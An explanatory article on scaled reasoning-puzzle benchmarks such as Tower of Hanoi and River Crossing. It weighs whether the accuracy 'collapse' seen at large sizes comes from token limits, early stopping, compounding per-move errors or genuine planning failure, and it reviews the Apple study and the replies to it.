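# Telling output length and compute limits apart from reasoning difficulty in scaled puzzle benchmarks

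## How a larger puzzle demands a longer answer

Scaled puzzle benchmarks test how well language models reason by giving them puzzles that a computer program can produce at any chosen size. The program, called a generator, takes a size setting N and produces a starting position and a goal, such as a stack of N disks and the peg it has to reach. A second program, the simulator, plays through the model's answer move by move, flags the first illegal move and checks whether the final position matches the goal. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models of early 2025 on four such puzzles and reported that accuracy fell to near zero beyond some size, which it called collapse. Critics replied the same month that a larger puzzle usually needs a longer written answer, so a failure at a large size may be due more to the length of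 the answer than to the difficulty of the puzzle.

Varying puzzle size still has advantages over using exam questions. Exam questions may already be in a model's training data, and researchers can't make an existing question slightly harder without changing other things about it. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants had done better on the 2025 questions. This suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data. With puzzles, a generator can produce new ones on demand, the prompt states every rule, and increasing N from 5 to 6 normally leaves the rules unchanged.

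### Terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including both the prompt and the output. Evaluators also set a token budget, the most tokens the model may generate in one response, which was 64,000 in the Apple study. A reasoning model uses part of this budget for a reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. Evaluators measure the trace's length in thinking tokens. Truncation occurs when a response reaches the budget before it is complete and the software cuts it off. In early stopping, the model itself ends or abbreviates its answer before reaching the budget.

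Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability. Raising the sampling temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable one. Runs at higher temperatures can differ, so evaluators repeat each puzzle (25 times per size in the Apple study) and report either the share of correct answers or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k is more lenient, since a model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%.

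### The four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg, and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the shortest solution, the solver shifts the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk once, then shifts the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.

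Checker Jumping is played on a line of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and an empty square between them. The two colors must swap places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over exactly one checker of the other color, but it may never move backward. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. The total is (N + 1)² − 1 moves, and since no move can be undone, every complete solution has exactly this length.

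| Size N | Tower of Hanoi: shortest solution | Checker Jumping: solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 15 moves |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 255 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 440 |

Hanoi's output grows unusually fast, even among tasks that researchers choose for their length. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of whether models trained on short problems can handle longer ones, reports weaker results on Hanoi than on its other tasks and notes that Hanoi is the only one whose output grows exponentially. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles above N = 12 to address concerns about context limits.

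River Crossing has N actors and their N agents on one bank of a river, with a boat that holds k people and cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle is a descendant of a riddle about jealous husbands in a collection from about 800 AD, and a close relative of the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proved that a solution to either version converts into a solution to the other with the same crossings, and worked out the smallest boat that will do: two seats for up to three pairs, three seats for four or five, four seats from six pairs on. (The original Apple experiments kept three seats beyond five pairs, which made those items impossible.)

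The number of crossings depends on the boat's capacity as well as on N. For a four-seat boat, *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) gives a simple routine in which two of each kind cross and one of each kind comes back, repeating until everyone is across. This takes 2N − 3 crossings, so the number grows linearly with N. Seven pairs in a four-seat boat need 11 crossings, the same number as three pairs in a two-seat boat.

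In the last puzzle, Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. Only the top block of a stack may move, either onto another stack or into an empty place. In the Apple version, the N blocks start in two stacks, with a third place left empty as workspace, and the goal is a single stack that alternates blocks from the original two. The shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N, although the number of possible arrangements grows factorially.

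### What changes along with size

Increasing N can raise four quantities, in proportions that vary by puzzle. The most visible is answer length, the number of moves or tokens that a correct final answer must contain in the required format. Answer length depends as much on the format as on the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the complete list of moves, whereas *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 puzzle types in English and Korean, requires only an integer, a short string, a few coordinates or an assignment of values. An evaluator can also request a compressed answer to a long puzzle, such as the final position or a program that prints the moves.

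The length of the reasoning trace is separate from the length of the answer. A puzzle with a one-word answer may need thousands of thinking tokens, while one with a long answer may need hardly any if the model has learned the routine. The Apple prompts partly link the two lengths because they include an instruction to write out the complete list of moves whenever the model explores a possible solution in its trace.

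The number of dependent steps also matters, because each one relies on the position left by those before it. A misplaced disk can make every later move illegal, whereas a mistake in a list of unrelated facts spoils only one entry. The Apple simulator fails the whole answer for a single wrong move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzles of adjustable size, notes that each extra disk in Hanoi doubles the length of the solution, so local errors compound quickly.

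The fourth quantity is the search needed to choose each step. Search is the main part of planning, which is finding the steps that solve the puzzle, as opposed to execution, which is carrying out steps already known. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the Apple study, Lawsen (2025) distinguishes search from solution length. He gives Hanoi a branching factor (the number of options to consider at each move) of 1 and constant work per move, and Blocks World a branching factor that grows with N². But Hanoi offers up to three legal moves at a time, so the figure of 1 holds only for a solver who already knows the rule for picking the right one. The N² figure assumes unlimited table space, whereas the Apple version has three places for stacks, which allows at most six legal moves for any N. Lawsen's broader point still holds, because choosing among six moves can require looking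 many moves ahead, while a solver who knows the Hanoi routine has no choice to make.

The wording of a prompt can change how much search a puzzle requires, even when N stays the same. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. He notes that finding a nearly shortest solution takes time proportional to N, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as N grows. The prompt in the revised Apple paper asks only for a sequence.

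The four quantities can change independently, so a larger N need not mean a harder puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. Choi and colleagues adjusted their generators until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75% on easy puzzles, 50% on medium ones and 25% on hard ones, and then looked at what had changed. In 7 of the 15 types, the obvious measure of size had not grown from easy to hard. Sudoku kept its nine-by-nine grid, but the number of clues fell from 41 to 33. In the English cipher task, the hidden text shrank from 20–24 characters to 6–10, yet accuracy dropped by 52 points because the hard version added a second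 layer of encryption. These results show that a benchmark can get much harder without its answers getting longer, but the count of seven depends on which settings the designers chose to adjust, so it doesn't estimate how often size matters in general.

### Rival explanations of a failure

Suppose a model solves Hanoi with five disks and fails with ten. The failure has six possible explanations. The response may have hit the token budget (truncation), or the model may have stopped before reaching it; Lawsen cites outputs in which a model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop to keep the answer short. The model may have known the procedure and made one slip in a thousand moves. Its step accuracy, the probability of carrying out one step correctly given the position before it, may have declined as the preceding text grew longer. This degradation in long contexts is easy to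 confuse with accumulated slips, but slips accumulate even when step accuracy stays constant. The model may also have failed to find a plan. Finally, the item may be faulty, because the puzzle has no solution or because the checker rejects correct answers.

Researchers can rule out unsolvable puzzles in advance. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size. But Hanoi is also the puzzle whose answers grow fastest, so this choice leaves open every explanation that involves length.

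For the rest, evaluators can change one condition of the test and see whether accuracy recovers. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | Token budget raised | Compressed answer requested | Solving steps supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Recovery, up to the size that fills the new budget | Recovery, provided the trace fits as well | Little change while the full list is still required, unless the trace had used up the budget |
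| Early stopping | Little change, unless the model adapts to the limit it expects | Recovery | Little change |
| Accumulated slips | Little change, unless the model uses the room to check its work | Recovery if a program will do; little if the model must still trace every move to reach a final position | Little change, since the model knew the steps |
| Degradation in long contexts | No recovery, and perhaps a decline if the trace grows | Recovery in so far as the trace shrinks too | Little change, unless the trace shrinks |
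| Failure to find a plan | Recovery only if the search had run out of room | No recovery | Recovery |
| Faulty or unsolvable item | No change | No change | No valid steps exist for an unsolvable puzzle; a faulty checker still rejects good answers |

The results of some of these tests can be hard to interpret. Writing a program for Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so a model may recall the program without being able to plan. "Supplying the steps" can also mean different kinds of help. For Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues put a recursive procedure in the prompt that determines every move. For Checker Jumping, they supplied a backtracking procedure, which tries moves and retreats from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. Several causes can also act together. For example, a model that makes mistakes may write a longer trace to correct them and then run out of budget.

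### Whether length is part of difficulty

Evaluators who agree on why a model failed a puzzle may still disagree about whether the need for many reliable steps is part of the puzzle's intrinsic difficulty, which is roughly what makes it hard apart from the length of the answer and the limits of the test. Lawsen holds that it is not. Shojaee and colleagues measure complexity by the minimum number of moves, which they call compositional depth, and Lawsen argues that this "conflates mechanical execution with problem-solving difficulty". On his view, a model that can state the solution but declines to write out a thousand moves has done the reasoning.

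The Apple group set out to measure how models execute logical steps, as well as how they understand the problem and explore possible solutions. It excludes tools such as a code interpreter for the same reason that a mathematics teacher might ask for an integral by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can reach it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* goes further and recommends Hanoi as a clean test of whether a model can keep track of long chains of dependence. Both groups therefore intend to measure what Lawsen regards as a confound.

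Shojaee and colleagues concede that compositional depth is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, because models managed Hanoi solutions of about a hundred moves but failed River Crossing at 11. They therefore use depth mainly to follow a model within a single puzzle. This only partly answers the objection, because a solver who knows the Hanoi routine needs no more planning for ten disks than for five, and nearly all the work added by extra disks is execution.

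Which definition is better depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Someone who plans to run a model unsupervised on a thousand-step procedure has good reason to count a slip at step 400 as the model's failure, but someone who wants to know whether the model can solve an unfamiliar problem learns little from that slip. The papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. The Apple group withdrew the impossible River Crossing items and the longest Hanoi puzzles, and nobody defends counting a truncated response as bad reasoning. The remaining disagreement is over slips, declining step accuracy and early stopping. Early stopping is the most awkward of these, since Lawsen calls it a reasonable engineering decision about output length and the Apple simulator scores it like any other wrong answer.

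## What accuracy curves and reasoning traces show as puzzles grow

An accuracy curve plots the share of puzzles a model solves against puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues based their claim of collapse on such curves. They also read the models' reasoning traces and found the first wrong move in failed answers. Their critics accept that accuracy fell but disagree about the cause, and much of the dispute is over whether the models made mistakes or stopped writing.

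### How the Apple group ran and graded the puzzles

The main comparison used two pairs of models, each matching a reasoning model with a close relative that answers without a reasoning trace. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and the other was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The group chose these models because it could read their traces. It also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, which hides its trace, at medium and high effort, and of a smaller model trained to imitate R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models ran at a sampling temperature of 1.

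A script searched each response for anything that looked like a list of moves. It deleted comments, rewrote the moves in a standard notation and passed the list to the simulator, which also recorded the type of any mistake. The group ran the same script over Claude's traces to find each distinct candidate solution and how far into the trace it appeared.

### Where accuracy collapsed

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves in the solution |
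|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Decline begins at N = 7 to 8 | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | N = 4 | 24 |
| River Crossing | N = 3 | 11 |
| Blocks World | N = 30 | Roughly proportional to N |

The exact puzzle size at which accuracy collapses depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and collapsed at nine. On Blocks World, its accuracy had already dropped to 44.1% at four blocks but didn't fully collapse until 30.

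Answer length is least likely to explain the Checker Jumping and River Crossing results. A complete answer to either puzzle takes at most a few hundred tokens at the size where accuracy collapses, so no plausible output limit could have cut it off. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from. The Hanoi results are more ambiguous because the answers are already long when accuracy starts to fall.

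Writing a reasoning trace helped only on medium-sized puzzles, where the reasoning models outscored their standard counterparts. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even with equal amounts of computation.

### What the traces contained

As puzzles grew, the number of thinking tokens increased at first and then fell as accuracy approached zero, even though most responses were well below the token limit. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign that current reasoning models can't make use of more computation once a puzzle becomes hard enough.

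The solutions inside Claude's traces also changed with puzzle size. With one to four disks, Claude often found a correct Hanoi solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, later attempts were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of the attempts anywhere in the trace were correct. Copying errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for the wrong final answers, since Claude rarely had a correct solution to copy. But this doesn't show how much effort the model put in, because a trace with few complete attempts would also contain few correct ones.

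The group prints two traces that are long for very different reasons. In the first, Claude attempts River Crossing with two pairs, which takes five crossings. It rejects three legal positions because it misreads the safety rule, then misses a real violation on the third crossing of its chosen plan and declares the plan correct. Neither the answer length nor the token budget contributes to this failure.

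The other trace comes from Hanoi with two disks. Claude finds the three-move solution at once and then goes over it six more times, which the group presents as overthinking. But at least two of the repeats include attempts to make sense of a supposed typo in the goal description. Some of the extra tokens therefore went on an unclear prompt, and a plot of tokens against puzzle size would count them as effort on the puzzle.

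### Where the first error falls

Critics objected that the models' Hanoi answers might have run into context limits. Shojaee and colleagues responded in the revised paper by reporting where the first errors occurred. With ten disks, which require 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100. With eight disks, which require 255, it came near move 40 according to one passage and near move 50 according to another, leaving about 200 moves still to write in either case. The group added that accuracy starts falling at seven or eight disks, when answers are still well within the limits.

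The reply is convincing on truncation. At about ten tokens per move, the first hundred moves use roughly a thousand tokens of a 64,000-token budget. If the trace had used up the budget, the model would not have reached its final answer. So truncation can't explain an illegal move that the model wrote with plenty of its budget left.

The positions of the first errors are weaker evidence of whether the model had a working plan. Even a small, constant chance of a slip at each move will usually produce one early in a list of a thousand moves, so a model that makes an early error may be executing a sound procedure imperfectly. The group points out that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. With a constant chance of slipping, the first error should come at about the same move for both sizes, on average. But individual runs vary a great deal by chance,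 so this difference is good evidence only if it holds across many runs.

On average across all sizes, reasoning models made their first error later than standard models, but their results varied more. At sizes where both kinds had collapsed, the standard models occasionally got further into the solution before failing, even though they did less thinking. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from this that a shortage of computation can't fully explain the failures. That conclusion is reasonable for those cases, although a trace is only useful if the model uses it to check moves.

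### What the format filter may have removed

Before analyzing the responses, the group filtered them to ensure they followed the requested format, including a list of moves. The paper doesn't explain how this filter treated answers in which the model starts the list correctly and then writes that the pattern continues. This matters because such answers are the main evidence for early stopping.

If the filter discarded abbreviated answers, the accuracy curve covers only the runs in which a model tried to write the whole solution, so early stopping could not have caused the collapse. But the curve would then leave out part of the models' behavior. If abbreviated answers passed the filter, the simulator would have marked them wrong, and the curve would combine refusals to write out the solution with errors in solving the puzzle.

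The cleaning step could also make an omission look like an illegal move. The script deleted any text after a "#" on a line, which is how programmers mark a comment. Suppose a model wrote the first 40 moves, added a comment that the middle section follows the same pattern, and then gave the last few moves. With the comment deleted, the simulator would receive a list with an unmarked gap and would probably report an illegal move near move 41. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility makes the position of a first error hard to interpret without the original response.

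The number of graded responses seems to have varied, since exactly 25 responses per size would make every published accuracy figure a multiple of 4%. R1's 18.2% on eight disks fits 2 out of 11 or 4 out of 22, and the 44.1% on Blocks World needs at least 34 responses. Filtering could explain the smaller number, and additional runs could explain the larger one. Counts of discarded responses at each size would have shown how much the filter mattered.

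### Evidence that models stopped early

Lawsen's example of early stopping came from scaling01, an X user who reran the Hanoi prompts and captured a model stopping "to avoid making this too long". thezvi's blog post *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* reproduces more observations from the same user, under the display name Lisan al Galib. Above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the problem and stated the algorithm in its trace, then answered without working through the moves. Token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks in the models scaling01 tested, which the user attributed to models declining to write out so many moves.

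These are informal reports, without counts of how many runs ended this way. They still show that early stopping occurs, which an accuracy curve alone would not reveal. Whether it caused the collapse remains unestablished, and the sizes don't quite match, since accuracy begins to fall at seven or eight disks, before token use peaks.

Lawsen acknowledges part of this problem in his corrected paper. He calculates that a 64,000-token budget has room for a Hanoi answer with 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. He concludes that the models stopped on their own, perhaps because they misjudged how much room they had. Both sides therefore agree that truncation did not cause the start of the Hanoi collapse, but they disagree about whether the answers at that point were unfinished or wrong.

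The first-error data favor the Apple group's explanation over Lawsen's. A list that stops after 45 legal moves is incomplete but contains no illegal move. If the typical failure with eight disks is an illegal move near the 40th or 50th, the model made a mistake before it had a chance to abbreviate the list. Lawsen's explanation would fit only if the script had turned many shortened lists into faulty ones, or if the paper counts the end of an incomplete list as its first failure.

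Early stopping could also cause errors indirectly. The size at which scaling01 saw Claude stop working through the moves, about seven disks, is close to where the Apple group saw accuracy start to fall. A model that writes 255 moves without working through them may well make more mistakes than one that tracks the pegs as it goes, so skipping the working in the trace to save effort could lead to an illegal move in the answer. But the model might instead skip the working because it can't do it reliably at that size.

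Falling token use fits both giving up and choosing not to enumerate. The Apple prompt required complete move lists in the trace as well as in the final answer, so a model that knows the algorithm but declines to write out a ten-disk draft shortens its trace by about 10,000 tokens. A model that cannot find a solution and abandons the search also produces a shorter trace. Only the text of the trace can show whether the model stated a correct procedure before it stopped.

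The commentators quoted in thezvi split along these lines. Kevin Bryan argued that developers train reasoning models to settle for an approximate answer when a full one would take too long, and that outside users can't turn this habit off. Colin Fraser replied in effect that the models were given the instructions and didn't carry out the steps, which was all the test needed to show. The blog's own view is that when a model doesn't do something, that is evidence it can't, but often weak evidence. Why the model doesn't do it matters for claims about the limits of reasoning, because a habit learned in training may disappear in the next version.

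### Falling effort on a puzzle with a short answer

A puzzle with a short answer rules out one of the two explanations, that the model uses fewer tokens to avoid writing out a long list. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) had already reported a similar fall in token use on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents on a grid containing trees. Each tent must stand beside its own tree, no two tents may touch, even diagonally, and numbers along the edges show how many tents belong in each row and column. The answer is the completed grid, which takes only a hundred single digits for a 10-by-10 puzzle.

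The two researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen's open model QwQ-32B-Preview. They measured puzzle size in cells (rows times columns) and counted all the tokens in each response, including the reasoning trace. None of the models solved a grid with more than 100 cells, and QwQ struggled above 20 to 25. Among the puzzles that R1 and o3-mini solved, token use rose roughly in line with the number of cells.

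o3-mini's token use peaked at around 100 cells, the size at which the model stopped solving the puzzles, and then declined. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest a "frustration" effect, in which harder puzzles no longer lead to more reasoning. The other models did not show the decline. A tendency to avoid long answers can't explain it, although o3-mini may still have avoided writing a long reasoning trace.

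At its high effort setting, o3-mini solved grids of up to 10 by 10 that it could not solve at lower settings, but it also used more tokens on small grids it could already solve. The size at which o3-mini's accuracy collapsed therefore depended partly on how its developer had set it to allocate effort. This doesn't show that more effort would have helped beyond 100 cells, where even the high setting failed.

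### Whether newer models collapse later

Later benchmarks responded to the complaint about output limits by changing how they choose puzzle sizes. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many tokens a solution needs before giving the puzzle to a model. It reserves 15% of the token budget and shrinks any puzzle whose prompt and solution would not fit in the rest. For Hanoi, it allows about 12 tokens per move and stops at eight disks for models with a 32,000-token output limit. An eight-disk solution takes about 3,060 tokens, which leaves most of the budget for the reasoning trace. After each run, it also flags responses that approached or exceeded the limit.

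Accuracy still fell sharply as the tasks became harder. On the ten hardest kinds of task, which include Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27.16%. Truncated answers are unlikely to have caused these low scores, given how the benchmark selects its puzzles. On Hanoi, the models Apple tested began to fail at about eight disks. The size cap prevents a model with a 32,000-token limit from being tested on the larger Hanoi puzzles that would show whether its collapse point has moved.

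*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, allows a more direct comparison because it tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside newer models. All six models solved Hanoi at difficulty Levels 1 and 2, and the weaker ones began to fail at Level 3. At Level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved puzzles, while accuracy had collapsed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Pro and the other two. At least two newer models can therefore solve harder Hanoi puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple group also tested. It is less clear how many more disks they can handle, because the levels describe difficulty across nine kinds of puzzle and do not correspond exactly to the puzzle sizes in the Apple study.

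The models ranked differently from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, which failed Level 4 of Hanoi, lasted longer than any other model on Checker Jumping, where collapse was widespread by Levels 5 and 6. It and Gemini 3 Pro also stayed reliable on River Crossing, while the other models often collapsed from Level 2 on. On Boolean satisfiability, where the answer is a short list of true or false values that make a formula true, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to Level 6. A model that does well on short answers and badly on Hanoi might have trouble with long outputs, but it might equally be better at some kinds of reasoning than others.

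The study's definition of collapse also limits what we can conclude from these results. It counts a readable answer that breaks a rule as a failure, and a response with no readable or complete answer within the budget as a collapse. Truncated responses, abbreviated lists and formatting errors would therefore all count as collapses. The researchers set the budget high enough to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels but did not raise it for the higher ones, so some of the collapses at high levels may be truncations. A smaller problem is that the published checking procedure for Checker Jumping could accept some illegal answers, because it allows a jump over any checker, while the rules allow only jumps over checkers of the other color.

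In a study of reasoning structure, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (June 2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. The answers are completed grids, as in Tents. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
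|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% (4,154) | 69.5% (10,180) | 58.1% (17,274) | 5.7% (19,862) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% (10,257) | 44.8% (19,033) | 21.0% (23,104) | 0% (23,609) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% (7,695) | 53.3% (20,633) | 44.8% (27,038) | 0% (36,787) |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% (10,602) | 56.2% (29,714) | 41.0% (43,751) | 1.0% (61,307) |

(The paper's discussion gives DeepSeek V3.2 a slightly different score on two levels, including 51.4% for human normal.)

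All four models collapsed at the hardest level, but their average token use kept rising, unlike in the Apple result. The change in token use varied by puzzle. GPT-5 used fewer tokens at the hardest level than at the one below it on 10 of the 21 puzzles. On Magnets, it solved all five normal puzzles with an average of 14,494 tokens and none of the hard ones with an average of 3,365. On Keen, an arithmetic puzzle, its token use nearly tripled between the same two levels, and it still solved none of the hard puzzles. Effort can therefore still fall near collapse in a 2025 model when answers are short, but this depends on the puzzle.

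Kimi K2's responses to the hard version of one puzzle, Lightup, averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, which is 2^16 and a common output limit. If that was the limit, all five responses must have reached it, since none could exceed it. Its average across all hard puzzles was only slightly lower, so truncation probably explains many of its failures there. Berdoz and colleagues take the poor results on hard puzzles as a sign of limits that more computation won't fix. Kimi K2's results don't support that conclusion, because many of its responses may have needed more tokens.

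The same results show that an accuracy curve can help find faulty items. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 failed every easy Solo puzzle (a form of Sudoku), yet GPT-5 solved all five normal ones and Kimi K2 solved four. A mistake in the easy puzzles or their instructions is a more likely explanation than the models being better at harder puzzles.

Overall, the collapse points have moved for some models and some puzzles, but accuracy still collapses. Both 2026 studies tested models released in 2025, so they don't show how large a puzzle the newest models can solve.

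### What separates a failed trace from a successful one

Berdoz and colleagues also compared the traces of solved and unsolved puzzles. They used language models to break each trace into claims, such as that a certain cell contains a tent, and to record which earlier claims each one relied on. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle's solution and rules. From this they calculated how many inference steps preceded the first false claim. The method is imperfect. When the researchers checked 200 of the recorded inferences by hand, about three quarters were fully correct.

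The researchers compared 10 failed attempts at Tents with 35 successful ones on grids of the same sizes, from 5 by 5 to 7 by 7. In the failed traces, the first false claim came about half as far into the chain of reasoning. The failed traces also contained 52% more claims, and a smaller share of them contributed to the model's solution. The researchers conclude that the failing models reasoned less directly from early on, rather than just making one late mistake. This is evidence that isolated slips were not the main cause of failure, at least on these small grids, but ten failures from one puzzle are too few to support a general rule.

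Before making this comparison, the researchers excluded truncated or aborted responses that had fewer than about 1,000 tokens and no usable reasoning. They attributed these responses to technical faults. The exclusion makes sense for a study of how models reason, but on large Hanoi puzzles the same rule could remove responses in which the model stated the algorithm and declined to go on. An evaluator who wants to measure early stopping would need to keep such responses and sort them separately.

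In the solved Tents puzzles, longer traces tended to contain a larger share of false claims, even among puzzles of the same size, and the link was strongest on the largest grids. A high token count may mean that a model is struggling and checking its work repeatedly. Because thinking token counts also fall near collapse, they are a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

### From a failed response to its cause

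Evaluators could learn more by sorting failed responses than by reporting only an accuracy score. The software that runs a model normally records whether a response ended on its own or reached the token limit, and a script can check whether the list of moves is complete. The Apple group could have used this information to divide its failed Hanoi answers into truncated, abbreviated, and complete but illegal ones. The revised paper doesn't include this breakdown, which is a large part of why the argument about early stopping continued.

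The illegal answers would still need explaining. A disk on the wrong peg at move 45 looks the same whether the cause was a slip, a long context or the lack of a plan. The trace may help, as it does when Claude misapplies the safety rule in River Crossing. But a model can state the right algorithm in its trace and then fail to follow it, and earlier studies cited in the Apple paper found that a trace and its final answer can disagree. The trace alone therefore isn't enough to establish the cause.

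## What token limits and compounding errors predict by calculation

Two of the explanations for collapse give numerical predictions before any model is run. The token budget and the length of an answer determine the largest puzzle whose answer fits, and the error rate per move determines how fast accuracy should fall as the number of moves grows.

### The largest answer that fits

In the first version of his comment, Lawsen claimed that the Hanoi answers could not fit in the token budget at the sizes where models failed. He read the Apple format as requiring models to repeat the full list of moves at every step. A solution of M moves would then contain about M² entries, so at five tokens per entry, a Hanoi puzzle with N disks would need about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens. Lawsen put the limit at seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which had 64,000 tokens, and at eight for o3-mini,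 which had 100,000. Accuracy fell at about those sizes, so the limit seemed to explain the collapse.

The Apple prompt asks for a complete list of moves once per solution, not once per move as the quadratic formula assumes, so the list's token count grows in proportion to the number of moves. The limits derived from the formula were also miscalculated. It gives 80,645 tokens for seven disks and 325,125 for eight, which puts the limits at six and seven disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens, which would have been impossible if the formula were right.

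The corrected version counts a single list at about ten tokens per move, or 10(2^N − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Tokens for one complete list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 81,910 | 0 |

Lawsen now gives the limit as 12 or 13 disks for the smaller budget and 13 for the larger. Thirteen disks would fit in 64,000 tokens only if a move took fewer than eight tokens, so 12 is the better figure for the smaller budget. That figure doesn't depend much on the estimate of ten tokens per move, because a 12-disk list still fits at 15.

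The correction removes most of the support for the claim that hard limits caused the collapse. An eight-disk answer takes 4% of the 64,000-token limit, so it would be truncated only if the trace used the other 96%, enough for 24 full drafts. Most responses ended well below the limit. Truncation becomes plausible at 11 or 12 disks, where one or two drafts in the trace leave too little room for the answer. At 13 or more disks, it is certain for any model that tries to write the whole list. Hard limits can therefore explain failures at the largest disk counts, which the Apple group later removed from the Hanoi curve, but not the start of the decline.

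Lawsen fell back on early stopping to explain the gap of about four disks between the limit and the start of the decline. Calculation cannot confirm this explanation, because it depends on what the models wrote.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, provided that every earlier move was right. It gets two moves right with probability p × p, and t moves with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the longest such task, which they call the horizon, is

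H = ln(s) / ln(p).

When per-step accuracy is close to 1, the horizon at a 50% success rate is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, one at 99.9% has 693, and one at 99.99% has 6,931. Sinha and colleagues conclude that gains that look negligible on one-step tests can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish.

In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets each move right 99.73% of the time would solve about 71% of puzzles with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. Its accuracy per move is the same at every size, but on a graph the drop in puzzles solved looks like a collapse.

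The same relationship makes progress on Hanoi look slow. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, which adds only one disk. To solve 20 disks half the time, a model could make only about one error per 1.5 million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) notes that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable on a task of many thousands of steps.

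Lawsen's earlier version of this calculation counts tokens instead of moves. Over 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk answer, a model with 99.99% accuracy per token succeeds just under 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% succeeds less than 0.005% of the time. Lawsen rejected the argument because he thought models can recognize their limits and adapt. That is a fair objection to the claim that long tasks are impossible for language models in general, but it is weaker when a model does write out the full list, because the Apple simulator doesn't let it retract an illegal move.

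### Checking the formula against the Apple results

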